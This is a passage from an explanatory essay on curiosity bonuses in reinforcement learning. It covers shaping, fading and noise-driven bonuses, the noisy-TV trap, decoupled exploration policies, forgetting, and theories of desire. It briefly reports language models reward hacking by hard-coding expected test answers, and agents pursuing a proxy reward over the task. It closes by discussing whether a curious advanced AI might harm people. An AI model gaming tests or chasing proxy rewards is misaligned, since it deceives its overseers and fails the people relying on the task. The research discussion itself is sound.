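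A designer who needs to protect the agent from the bonus throughout training would prefer to take the bonus back. One who mainly needs a good final policy could choose the potential over histories, if some measure of progress never falls and has a realistic limit. The conversion by Forbes and colleagues requires less, since it works with ordinary counts and prediction errors without changes to them.

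### Where the guarantee stops

These theorems all concern the best policies, or policies close to them, and a finite training run may find neither. Bahrpeyma stresses that a potential can leave the best policy unchanged and still help or hinder learning.

If a designer adds the same constant c to every potential, each step's reward changes by −(1 − γ)c and the return of every policy shifts equally, so the change should make no difference. Yet Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably improves how well potential-based rewards work with deep networks.

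Many algorithms also store old transitions and learn from them again later, which can break the guarantee. If the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps an outdated potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the same current potential restores the cancellation, but the agent then learns from a reward that changes with every update. The theorem does not show whether a deep network can cope with that.

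The most direct evidence that converting a bonus can preserve the task but lose the bonus's benefit comes from the game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Bahrpeyma, Forbes and co-workers found in 2025 that agents using the earlier potential-based corrections did no better there than an agent with no added reward. Their new method kept the bonus's advantage. It uses the agent's separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action looks worse than average for the task, the method lowers the bonus until the action looks worse than average overall. For the other actions, it raises the bonus where necessary so that the total is at least average.

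This gives up some certainty, because the correction is only as good as the estimates, which are poor early in training, especially before the agent has earned any task reward. The guarantee holds if the agent's policy has stabilized by the time training converges, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

### Limiting the bonus by the task reward

A designer can limit the effect of the bonus without changing its form. The agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, but its task reward must not fall below what it could earn by pursuing the task alone. A standard way to enforce this is to subtract a penalty of λ times any shortfall, and to raise λ for as long as the shortfall persists. The task reward then has a weight of 1 + λ and the bonus a weight of 1, so at λ = 9 the bonus has a tenth of the task reward's weight.

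Forbes and colleagues describe a method, published by Chen and co-workers in 2022, that raises the weight of the bonus in environments that need a lot of exploration and lowers it where the bonus is less useful. This automates the search for a harmless β, which designers had been doing by hand. Forbes and colleagues object that the method needs extra settings, networks and optimisation steps, and that it doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. Their own conversions add almost no computation.

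A condition on task reward also gives little protection in the tasks where designers most want a bonus. In the nine-room maze, an agent without a bonus earned zero, so an agent that watched television forever would still meet the condition. The condition would begin to protect the task only after the agent had found the goal. It suits games such as Gravitar better, where agents already scored points without a bonus and did worse with one.

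## What remains of the drive after the bonus fades or is removed?

Potential-based rewards and limits on the bonus control what an agent does while the program is still paying it. Designers more often rely on the bonus coming to an end. When the payments stop, the weights of the agent's network stay as they were, and the agent behaves as before until further training changes them. What remains of the drive depends on how the bonus ended, if it ended at all:

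- The bonus shrinks by itself as the agent gets to know its world.
- Noise keeps the bonus alive.
- The program resets the bonus at the start of every episode, so it never runs out.
- The designer lowers the bonus or switches it off.

### A bonus that fades by itself

Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge using only a curiosity bonus. Once the bonus for picking up keys was gone, nothing rewarded the agents for continuing to do it, and their uneven scores suggest that the habit weakened. The agents were still being rewarded elsewhere, though, so they may have left the keys for larger bonuses. In later runs with a task reward, the choice between two versions of the bonus made less difference to how many rooms the agents found. Burda and colleagues think this is because the task reward preserves useful behaviour.

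A bonus that fades towards zero can still bias the policy for a whole training run. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that the learned policy is biased for as long as the bonus is above zero. Suppose an agent explores a grid of 1,600 squares and, as in the coin example, delaying the goal by one step lowers its return by about 0.006. With a bonus of 0.1/√n, a square stops being worth a one-step delay only after 273 visits, or roughly 437,000 visits over the whole grid. A bonus of 0.1/n would fall to that level after 16 visits per square, or about 26,000 in all. But Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus that falls that fast gives no guarantee of finding the best policy. The slower decline that the theory requires can therefore distort the policy throughout a run of practical length.

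Whitney and colleagues tested agents with and without a bonus on a grid of this size, with one goal. They gave each agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so finding the goal was no longer a problem. The agent without a bonus quickly settled on the best route, while the agent with one kept seeking out new squares at a slow, steady rate.

Replaying stored experience prolongs the bonus's effect, because each transition keeps the bonus it earned at the time. Suppose an agent has visited a room 100 times under a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Its next visit will earn about 0.10, but the hundred stored bonuses average 0.19, so an agent that learns from them overrates the room. Similarly, if the designer set the bonus weight β to zero halfway through a run, the stored rewards would still include the old bonus until newer experience replaced them.

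### A bonus that noise keeps alive

The bonus does not fade when it comes from random noise. The agent that moved back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge was still doing so at convergence. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which the bonus also persists for several kinds of agent. Each episode uses a new maze of 21 by 21 squares, and at every step each fragment of wall takes one of five colours at random. Stepping into a wall ends the episode. A maze with 200 wall fragments has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible colourings, so the agent will almost never see the same image twice.

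An agent with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore, because stepping back and forth between two squares produced a new picture every time, which was enough to earn the bonus. An agent whose bonus used inverse-dynamics features, which can ignore colours that the agent doesn't control, learned to follow each branch to its end and then turn back, sometimes retracing a few dozen steps.

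The same researchers suspect a milder source of this kind in the Atari game Pitfall!, where a clock on the screen makes every moment look slightly different. Their agent averaged 9,400 points with a bonus that included random network distillation and 15,200 without that part. This is weak evidence that the clock was responsible, because it is one of three explanations they offer and the 15,200 average had a spread of 9,400 over three runs.

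### A bonus that resets by design

The Never Give Up agent multiplies an episodic bonus, which resets with each attempt, by a lifetime factor limited to between 1 and 5. As the game becomes familiar, the lifetime factor settles at 1, so the episodic bonus stays at full strength.

A policy trained on this bonus will always be partly driven by it. The exploring behaviour is built into the value function, so according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues it "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained a policy without the bonus alongside the exploring ones. One network learns 32 policies at once and takes β, the weight on the bonus, as an input ranging from 0 to 0.3. Setting β to 0 stops the agent exploring. The task-only policy uses a discount factor of 0.997, and the most exploratory one uses 0.99, because bonuses arrive at almost every step and the agent doesn't need to look as far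 ahead.

The table compares this agent, run with β at 0, with an agent that has a single policy and always receives the bonus. The last column shows a similar learner with no bonus. All scores are averages of three runs:

| Game | One policy, always with bonus | 32 policies, run with β = 0 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −9.4 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| Venture | 876 | about 1,700 | about 2,000 |
| Private Eye | about 60,600 | about 100,000 | about 32,500 |
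| Montezuma's Revenge | about 8,700 | about 10,400 | about 2,300 |
| Pitfall! | about 9,400 | about 8,400 | −3.5 |
| Breakout | 864 | 533 | 838 |
| Beam Rider | about 114,600 | about 68,700 | about 111,100 |

In Pong, the permanent bonus ruined the single curious policy's performance, and adding a task-only policy almost completely restored it. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the task-only policy did far better than an agent that had never had a bonus, so it benefited from the other policies' exploration. But it did worse than the single curious policy in Breakout and Beam Rider. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think what the shared network learns from the bonus still interferes slightly with the task-only policy.

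In another experiment, the same trained network ran with β, the weight on the bonus, at 0 (the task-only policy) and at 0.3 (the exploring policy). In Q\*bert and many other games, the two learning curves were similar, and the exploring policies seemed to converge on the task-only one. In Pitfall! and Beam Rider, the policies behaved very differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploring policy scored higher. Scores above 16,000 require the agent to reach the second level through a long series of moves that earn no immediate reward, and the task-only policy had trouble learning the value of these moves. This comparison is close to turning the drive on and off, but the task-only policy never had the bonus in its own reward, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent does after losing it.

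### When the bonus leaks into the task-only policy

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, examined the interference with a small test called "random coin". The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The best policy for the task is to take the shortest path to the coin, but a large enough novelty bonus makes it better to avoid the coin, because ending the episode also ends the bonuses. For example, if each new square gave a bonus of 0.02, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could collect a discounted total of about 1.73 by visiting new squares for 200 steps.

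Never Give Up uses one network for both its exploring policies and its task-only policy. This can work in principle, but as the weight of the bonus increased, the task-only policy also struggled to collect the coin, although its own reward contained no bonus. The network had to represent large values for the exploring policies and small ones for the task, and these interfered with each other. So removing the bonus from a policy's reward doesn't fully protect that policy if it shares network weights with policies that still have one.

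Agent57 uses two separate networks, one that estimates future task reward and one that estimates future bonus:

value of an action = task value + β × bonus value

Agent57 estimates future task rewards and future bonuses with separate networks, which made the task-only policy much less sensitive to the weight of the bonus. When the researchers combined the two estimates in one network, Agent57's performance on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a paper on making Agent57 learn from less data, explains that the separation keeps the training signals for the two estimates from interfering, which helps most when the bonus fits the task badly.

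Agent57 also adjusts how curious it is. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies, trying several and increasingly favoring those that have done best, judged by game score alone. The agents that collect experience base this choice on their last 160 episodes, but pick a policy at random half the time so they can detect when a different one becomes better.

In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the agent favoured exploratory policies early in training and shifted towards task-driven ones later. In Hero it generally preferred a large bonus throughout. The bandit selects policies only by score, so this lasting preference probably means that curiosity was helping the agent to score rather than capturing it. The exploratory policies stay in the network after the bandit stops favouring them, and a change of input brings them back.

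### Two policies that learn from the same experience

A designer can train separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, instead of one network with an adjustable exploration bonus. The exploration policy gathers experience, and the task policy learns from that experience using only the task rewards. At the end, the designer discards the exploration policy.

Whitney and colleagues call their version DEEP. Its explorer learns only from the bonus, which the program recalculates whenever it trains on an old transition, so the explorer doesn't learn from outdated rewards. To choose an action during training, the program multiplies the probabilities that the task policy and the explorer give to each action, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the explorer gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the results are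 about 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01. The agent mostly takes the more novel of the two actions that are good for the task and almost never takes the bad one.

In the grid with the skilled starting data, DEEP explored far more than the agent with an ordinary bonus, but its task policy learned as fast as an agent with no bonus. On simulated control tasks with frequent rewards, the ordinary bonus often lowered performance and DEEP didn't. So how much an agent explores during training doesn't have to determine how it behaves afterwards.

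Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, let the explorer learn from the task reward and the bonus together. Several of their task policies scored higher than agents with an ordinary bonus, with up to about 40% fewer interactions with the environment. They were also less sensitive to the bonus's weight and how fast it faded.

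The task policy learns from the explorer's actions, which it might not have taken itself. One of Schäfer and colleagues' methods corrects for this by weighting each action by the task policy's probability of taking it divided by the explorer's. If the task policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the explorer gives it 0.1, the weight is 5. If the explorer gives it 0.001, the weight is 500, and a single such action can throw off the training. The researchers saw unstable results in several tasks. Adding a penalty that keeps the two policies from drifting apart made training steadier. The penalty may also carry some of the explorer's habits into the task policy, but the researchers focused on stability and scores.

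### Lowering or stopping the bonus

The designer can also keep a single policy and reduce β, the bonus weight, during training. Caron and colleagues define the weight so that it can decline over time, but the rate of decline is hard to choose. Schäfer and colleagues found that slowly fading bonuses disrupted training and quickly fading ones had too little effect on exploration. They add that a designer who searches through many settings is already exploring on the agent's behalf, since the best setting may be one that happens to lead towards the solution.

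Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted Never Give Up to drop its bonus completely once further exploration stopped improving the task-only policy. They considered this difficult because the bonus would have to fade at a rate that matched how fast that policy learned.

Dai and colleagues tracked the entropy of a language model's writing under their staircase schedule, which came close to measuring behaviour after the bonus was reduced. But they tracked it only on the model's training task, so their results don't show whether the model would favour unusual text in other kinds of work.

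Another approach is to train the agent on curiosity first and on the task later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review, describes methods such as Plan2Explore and MAX, in which a policy trained only on a bonus gathers data for a model of the world. The agent can then use that model for many tasks, and the exploring policy can serve as the starting point for a task policy. A task policy that starts with the explorer's weights would be a natural place to look for a leftover drive.

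In their large study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros., then continued training them in one of two other levels. In the level that looked similar to the first, the agents had a clear head start over agents that began from scratch. In the level with a night-time colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features did. This shows that skills learned through curiosity can transfer, but because curiosity was still the only reward in the second phase, the experiment can't show whether an appetite for novelty outlives the bonus.

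### How quickly training erases earlier behaviour

If the designer removes the bonus and continues training on the task, the old behaviour may not last long. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) measured how fast agents lose skills. They gave a simulated robot arm four jobs to do in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The arm started with a policy that could do only the last two.

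While the agent was learning to hammer, it forgot its other skills, and its success rate at pushing an object around a wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, it assigned low probability to the original policy's actions throughout that task. It eventually relearned the task, but in a different way. Ordinary further training worked no better than training from scratch.

The arm forgot the later jobs because it hadn't yet reached them in training. Adapting the network to the situations it was meeting disrupted what it did elsewhere. Wołczyk and colleagues saw the same thing in Montezuma's Revenge, with an agent that already knew how to play from the seventh room onwards and then had to start from the beginning. Its success in the seventh room fell considerably and began to recover only when it got back there after about 20 million steps.

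Agents seem especially likely to lose behaviour that earns no immediate reward. The game NetHack contains a puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment the player needs later. An agent that continued training on the game's rewards lost its ability to solve the puzzle, because other strategies earned reward sooner. Agents may lose novelty-seeking in the same way after a designer removes the bonus, since it no longer earns immediate reward.

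These results suggest that a leftover drive would soon disappear, but they concern task skills, which need a long sequence of correct actions that a small disruption can break. After 100,000 steps, the arm always failed at the wall task, though its policy still assigned a high probability to some of the right actions. A general tendency to seek unfamiliar places needs less precision and might outlast the skills the agent used to reach them.

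Designers can also preserve old behaviour on purpose. One method keeps a sample of situations from the earlier training and penalises the agent for acting differently in them. With this penalty, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. The same penalty would protect the novelty-seeking of an agent first trained with a curiosity bonus, along with its skills. Wołczyk and colleagues say that working out which behaviours to keep and which to forget is still an open problem.

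### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained an agent with a bonus, removed the bonus, and then tested the agent for novelty-seeking in a new setting. The choice of agent matters for such a test, because some agents cannot seek novelty in general. A policy that sees only the last four frames has no record of where it has been. It can learn to head for a particular doorway that used to be new, or for the sort of thing that was usually new, such as doors. It can't recognise that it has already been in this room today. Never Give Up has a memory that lasts for the episode and learned to explore mazes it had never seen, so an agent of that kind is a better candidate. An experiment could go as follows:

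1. Train agents with a memory on many random mazes, with a task reward for reaching a goal. Give one group an episodic bonus and a second group none. Train a third group on the first group's recorded experience, using only the task rewards.
2. Set β to zero, delete the stored bonuses and continue training all three groups on the task. Save a copy of each agent at the moment of removal and after 100,000, 1 million and 10 million further steps.
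3. Freeze the weights of every copy and place it in a new kind of maze. If its network receives the latest bonus as an input, as Never Give Up's does, set that input to zero.
4. Put the goal in plain view, with an unexplored side passage on the way, and vary the length of the detour from one step to twenty. Count how often the agent enters the passage. Then replace the passage with a television.

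The goal has to be in view because otherwise exploring an unfamiliar maze is a sensible way to find the goal, and agents with no history of bonuses would explore too. The third group shows whether any difference comes from the bonus itself or from the wider experience it produced.

The copies saved when the bonus is removed serve as a check on the test. If they enter the passage no more often than agents that never had a bonus, either the drive didn't carry over to new mazes or the test can't detect it. If they enter it more often, the later copies show how quickly the difference shrinks, and whether it reaches zero or levels off above it. The experimenters should also run every copy in the mazes it trained on. The task reward directly discourages detours there, so an agent could stop taking them in those mazes and still take them in new ones.

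## Is novelty something such an agent wants for its own sake?

The detour experiment would show whether an agent still seeks novelty after its bonus is gone, but not why. The agent might seek new places for their own sake (as a final end) or because new places have led to the goal before (as an instrumental end). It might also do both, like the father in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep.

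An agent that valued novelty only for what it leads to should lose interest in a noisy TV, because the screen leads to nothing else, while an agent that valued novelty for its own sake would not have that reason to leave. Papers call the novelty bonus "intrinsic reward", and philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake "intrinsic", but the shared word doesn't settle which kind of agent this is.

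### A bonus that counts like the task

An agent in the nine-room maze values the doorway out of room 1 as a means to the rewards beyond it. It values the goal, and any room that still carries a novelty bonus, for the reward it receives there. The program adds the goal reward and the bonus together before the agent learns from them, and it gives the bonus whether or not the agent ever reaches the goal. On this argument, novelty is as much an end in itself for the agent as the goal is.

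The argument assumes that the program is an agent with ends. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) defends that assumption by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the program trains on examples with known right answers. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, so Butlin concludes that only reinforcement learning systems are agents.

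In the encyclopedia's formulation of Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder based the theory on neuroscience, and he thinks the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. An agent with a count-based bonus seems to desire novelty by this definition, because its table of counts represents how new a state is and the bonus drives its learning.

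Critics find the theory hard to accept because it allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. Such a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different problem. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or consciously works for, while in learning theory it is whatever reinforces behaviour. If these are two different things, a theory of reinforcement doesn't explain what desire is. The objection is stronger for a program, whose "reward" is a number that the designer chose to call a reward.

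It is also unclear what counts as the agent. In random network distillation, the networks that measure novelty are separate from the policy, so the whole training program represents novelty but the policy alone may not. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. If they are right, we have to say what the agent includes before asking what it wants.

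Taken literally, Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that an agent desires nothing once training stops, because its weights are frozen and it no longer learns from rewards. This would be so even if the agent kept watching the television. In the later version of the theory, by Arpaly and Schroeder, an organism desires something if its reward system treats it as a reward on receipt. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) changes this condition, so that the reward system must expect or predict that the thing will be rewarding. An agent whose designer has just set β to zero would then still want novelty for as long as its value function kept predicting the bonus.

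### A stand-in for useful information

In the Bayes-adaptive account, novelty is a means to task reward. *BAMDP Shaping* defines the value of information as the additional task reward an ideal agent can expect from the same place when it uses what it has observed rather than only its starting beliefs.

Suppose a goal worth 1 is behind one of two doors, each ten steps away, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. An agent that picks the right door gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. One that picks the wrong door has to walk back and go to the other, so it gets 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. An agent that guesses averages about 0.82, so a sign that names the right door is worth about 0.08. Information that doesn't help the agent reach the goal, such as the colour of a lamp it will never need or an hour of television static, is worth nothing.

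On this view, designers reward novelty because it tends to go with valuable information, which many learning algorithms don't otherwise take into account. The noisy TV is an exception, because its images are novel but carry no valuable information. This explains well why designers use a bonus and when it fails, but the agent may pursue the bonus itself rather than the information it is supposed to indicate.

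*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a kind of mind that would avoid this mistake. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx suggests that biological reward signals only teach. They are evidence about another quantity, "basic value", much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who knows that a reward signal is artificial can discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they understand it.

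An agent built this way could treat the bonus from static as misleading evidence, but it would need some way of recognising it as misleading. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary learning goes wrong if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is a proxy for healthy eating, and prediction error in front of a television misleads in the same way. The agents in the noisy-TV experiments have no separate quantity to check the bonus against.

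*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding a means as if it were an end can do a lot of damage. Its example has three states: a waiting state, a middle state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal state that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state. If the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, an agent that keeps going through the middle state to the goal gets 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

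Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 for being in the middle state, since it is on the way to the goal. The agent can stay there and get 5 per step, while going on to the goal yields only 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. So it stays, and its reward by the designer's true measure is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, treating means even slightly as ends leads to this outcome.

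They write about reward functions that reflect people's beliefs about how to reach their goals, and they don't discuss curiosity bonuses. The example also needs a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a means that it can hold on to indefinitely. An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't meet the second condition because it fades with familiarity, but a television that keeps producing surprises does.

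### A means for evolution or the designer

A novelty drive may serve the purpose of whoever gave it to the agent. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a framework for studying this, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extended it. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, for example by how much it eats, and the researchers search for the reward function that makes a learning agent score highest. During its life, the agent learns from the reward function, not from the fitness score.

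In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. The researchers gave the bird a reward for eating plus a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5 and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9, so old places become interesting again and the bonus never runs out. The search varied the two weights:

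| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, random actions | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best weights found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worst. It planned with a model that wrongly assumed its present observation contained everything relevant, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The bonus made up for this by sending the bird through the corridors systematically. A potential-based reward couldn't have done the same, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bird got stuck by following the policy that was best for eating under its model.

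In another experiment, an agent could open boxes that contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward function gave a slightly smaller penalty for being hungry with a box half open (−0.01) than for other hungry states (−0.05), so the agent learned to find and open the boxes before they contained food. Some other reward functions led agents to be captured by opening boxes, even without any noise in the environment. Those agents kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

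The agent is rewarded directly for exploring, so Singh, Lewis and colleagues class exploring as a primary reward, one the agent has from the start of its life, even though in evolutionary terms exploring is a means to eating. They cite the psychological evidence that made most researchers give up the idea that animals learn to like exploring because it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link. A learned reward also loses its power unless it is often paired with the thing it predicts, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its power without such pairing. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

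This work supports the view that novelty is an end for the agent, and explains why it looks from outside like a means. Singh, Lewis and colleagues go further and say that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is itself reproductive success.

The experiments show that a novelty drive can help an agent, but not that evolution would have produced this one. The researchers supplied the measure of recency because they expected it to help, and in the bird's world the search only had to find two weights. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, present the same approach as a design method. The designer gives the agent goals that differ from the designer's own, chosen so that pursuing them serves the designer's goals.

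### Habits that training leaves behind

All of these accounts assume that an agent pursues whatever it is rewarded for. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to get pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce such agents. Reward changes the network during training so that it tends to repeat the actions that came before reward.

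Burda and colleagues' agent that moved back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge could be like this. The bonus reinforced stepping through the doorway, so the agent learned to do it. It could behave this way without representing surprise or aiming at it. The same encyclopedia article describes a similar problem for the most common theory of desire, on which wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a stricter version, on which someone who wants a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe will bring it about.

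The stricter version suggests that an experimenter could tell an end from a habit by blocking the agent's usual route to the television and leaving open another route it already knows. An agent that aims at the changing picture should take the other route, while one acting from habit would keep trying the old one. None of the television experiments described earlier included this check.

Turner limits his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. Many of the curious agents in games used such methods. But the simulated bird planned by adding up the rewards its model predicted, so its reward function determined its goal. The limit may also be unclear, because a network trained without a model might learn to plan internally, and could then plan for reward.

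TurnTrout has since responded to the claim that language models' "reward hacking" refutes him. In almost all observed cases, he says, the model found an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. That is different from seeking reward for its own sake. Watching a noisy TV looks like another unintended solution, so capture alone doesn't show that an agent wants its bonus.

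*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates those desires. On this view, a novelty bonus would help determine how the demon changes them. The agent might come to desire novelty in general, or only something that used to accompany it, such as doors.

### Three tests for the noisy-TV agent

If novelty is only a means to the task, an agent should lose interest once it can tell from its model that there is nothing more to learn. An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a fair coin being flipped if the bonus weight β is large enough, so its reward makes being wrong a goal in itself, whether or not the agent can learn anything. An agent rewarded for learning progress should leave, though a poor estimate of its progress may keep it there for a while.

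The learning-progress agent, however, would read the whole wall of 1,000 useless switches before walking to the goal, as long as each reading improved its model. An agent that valued information only for its use in the task would ignore the wall, so the learning-progress agent doesn't treat knowledge as a means to the task.

An agent can want something for its own sake and still be satiated by it. The simulated bird is satiated for one step each time it eats, but eating is still one of its ends. What satiates an agent can show what it is after. A count-based agent loses interest in a television with four fixed channels, a learning-progress agent in whatever it has mastered or can't improve on, and a prediction-error agent in predictable things but not in static. An episodic bonus is more like hunger, because it returns in each new episode.

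The rate at which an agent gives up task reward for novelty is more revealing. On the usual view, as the encyclopedia describes it, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if it could satisfy only one and other things were equal. In the example with the coin and a goal 50 steps away, with β at 0.01, the goal has to be worth more than about 1.65 before the agent will leave the coin. If β doubles, that threshold doubles to about 3.3.

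That agent already knows the way to the goal, so further exploration has no use. If it wanted novelty only as a means to the goal, the amount of goal reward it gives up for novelty should have fallen to zero. We would expect that amount to stay the same, however much the agent knows, if it wanted both novelty and the goal for their own sake.

Trained agents rarely give novelty a constant weight relative to reward, because designers often rescale the bonus or lower β during training. In Agent57, each exploring policy pursues novelty as an end, with its own fixed weight. Novelty is only a means in the choice among the policies, which depends only on game score, so a curious policy that stops helping the score will be chosen less often.

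| Test | Prediction-error agent | Learning-progress agent | Agent whose bonus has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves when there is nothing to learn? | No, if β is large enough | Yes, if the program measures progress well | Its reward gives it no reason to stay |
| Does the drive satiate? | Yes for predictable things, no for noise | Yes, for each thing in turn | The bonus has run out, but habits may remain |
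| Trades novelty for the task at a steady rate? | Yes, at a rate set by β | Yes for progress, but progress slows | Nobody has measured this |

The first two columns describe what the best policy for each reward would do. Real agents only approximate it, and some with a television in their maze learned to reach the goal anyway. For the agent whose bonus has faded, the answers depend on which theory of desire is right. On Schroeder's theory, it no longer wants novelty, since novelty no longer drives its learning. On the stricter disposition theory, it still wants novelty if it still does whatever it expects will lead to new things. The detour experiment, run with detours of different lengths, would measure how far out of its way such an agent still goes for novelty.

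### Agents built only to seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agents of Orseau and colleagues avoid several of these difficulties. They have no task reward, so the bonus can't be a means to one. They also choose actions by calculating how much reward each plan would bring across all the worlds they consider possible, so they aim at the reward directly and don't just repeat what training reinforced. This makes them the strongest candidates among artificial agents for having novelty or knowledge as a final end.

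Even so, the agent's goal isn't always the one the name suggests. The Shannon agent wants improbable observations, which amount to knowledge only in worlds without chance. The agent with Viteri and colleagues' Absolute reward wants to change its mind, so it would rather learn three bits slowly than four at once. Only the agent rewarded for information gain pursues something close to what a person would call knowledge.

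With a finite number of possible worlds, that agent may also reach a point where its beliefs no longer change. Every action then has a value of zero, so it would have no reason to prefer reading a book to standing still. The Shannon agent never reaches this state in a noisy world, because there is always another improbable observation to come.

The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone are closer to practice. They did not pursue the score, which is easy to miss because finding new things in games usually earns points too. The difference became obvious in Bank Heist, where a similar agent passed up points by leaving the banks alone.

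### A curiosity drive in advanced AI

If designers give a much more capable system a lasting curiosity drive, whether it wants novelty for its own sake becomes a safety question. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects that some designers will do this. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he describes three kinds of innate drives that a designer could build into a system with general, human-like intelligence. Some, such as curiosity, are plausibly essential for general intelligence. Others, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends, are part of human nature but not essential in the same way. A designer could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to predict stock prices correctly.

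Byrnes is concerned because a designer who includes only what the system needs to be intelligent would include curiosity and might leave out kindness. He argues that we should expect brain-like systems to have radically non-human and dangerous motivations unless people work to prevent it.

It is less certain that curiosity is essential than that kindness is optional. Bonuses have helped a great deal in only a few games, and the gains for language models have mostly been modest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards mainly as a way to make up for an agent's limitations. They cite economists who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do better to aim directly at the final goal. A more capable system might therefore need less curiosity, although no real system will understand the world completely.

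Elon Musk took the opposite view about safety when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He said that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without. The idea has some appeal, since people are complicated and hard to predict, and a system that wanted to learn about them would lose that chance if they disappeared.

How far an agent's curiosity would protect people depends on what its bonus measures. A system with a prediction-error bonus would want whatever it predicts worst, and random noise is harder to predict than a person. A system with a bonus for learning progress would find people interesting only while it was still improving its model of them. In either case, people would have to be more interesting than anything else the system could do with the same land, energy and computers, including experiments that would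 harm them.

Training might also fail to produce the intended drive. If Turner is right, rewarding a system for curiosity would leave it with whatever tendencies earned the reward, and these might not amount to wanting to understand the world. A designer could add a separate reward for people's welfare, but the protection would then come from that reward, and the curiosity drive would compete with it, with β setting the trade-off.
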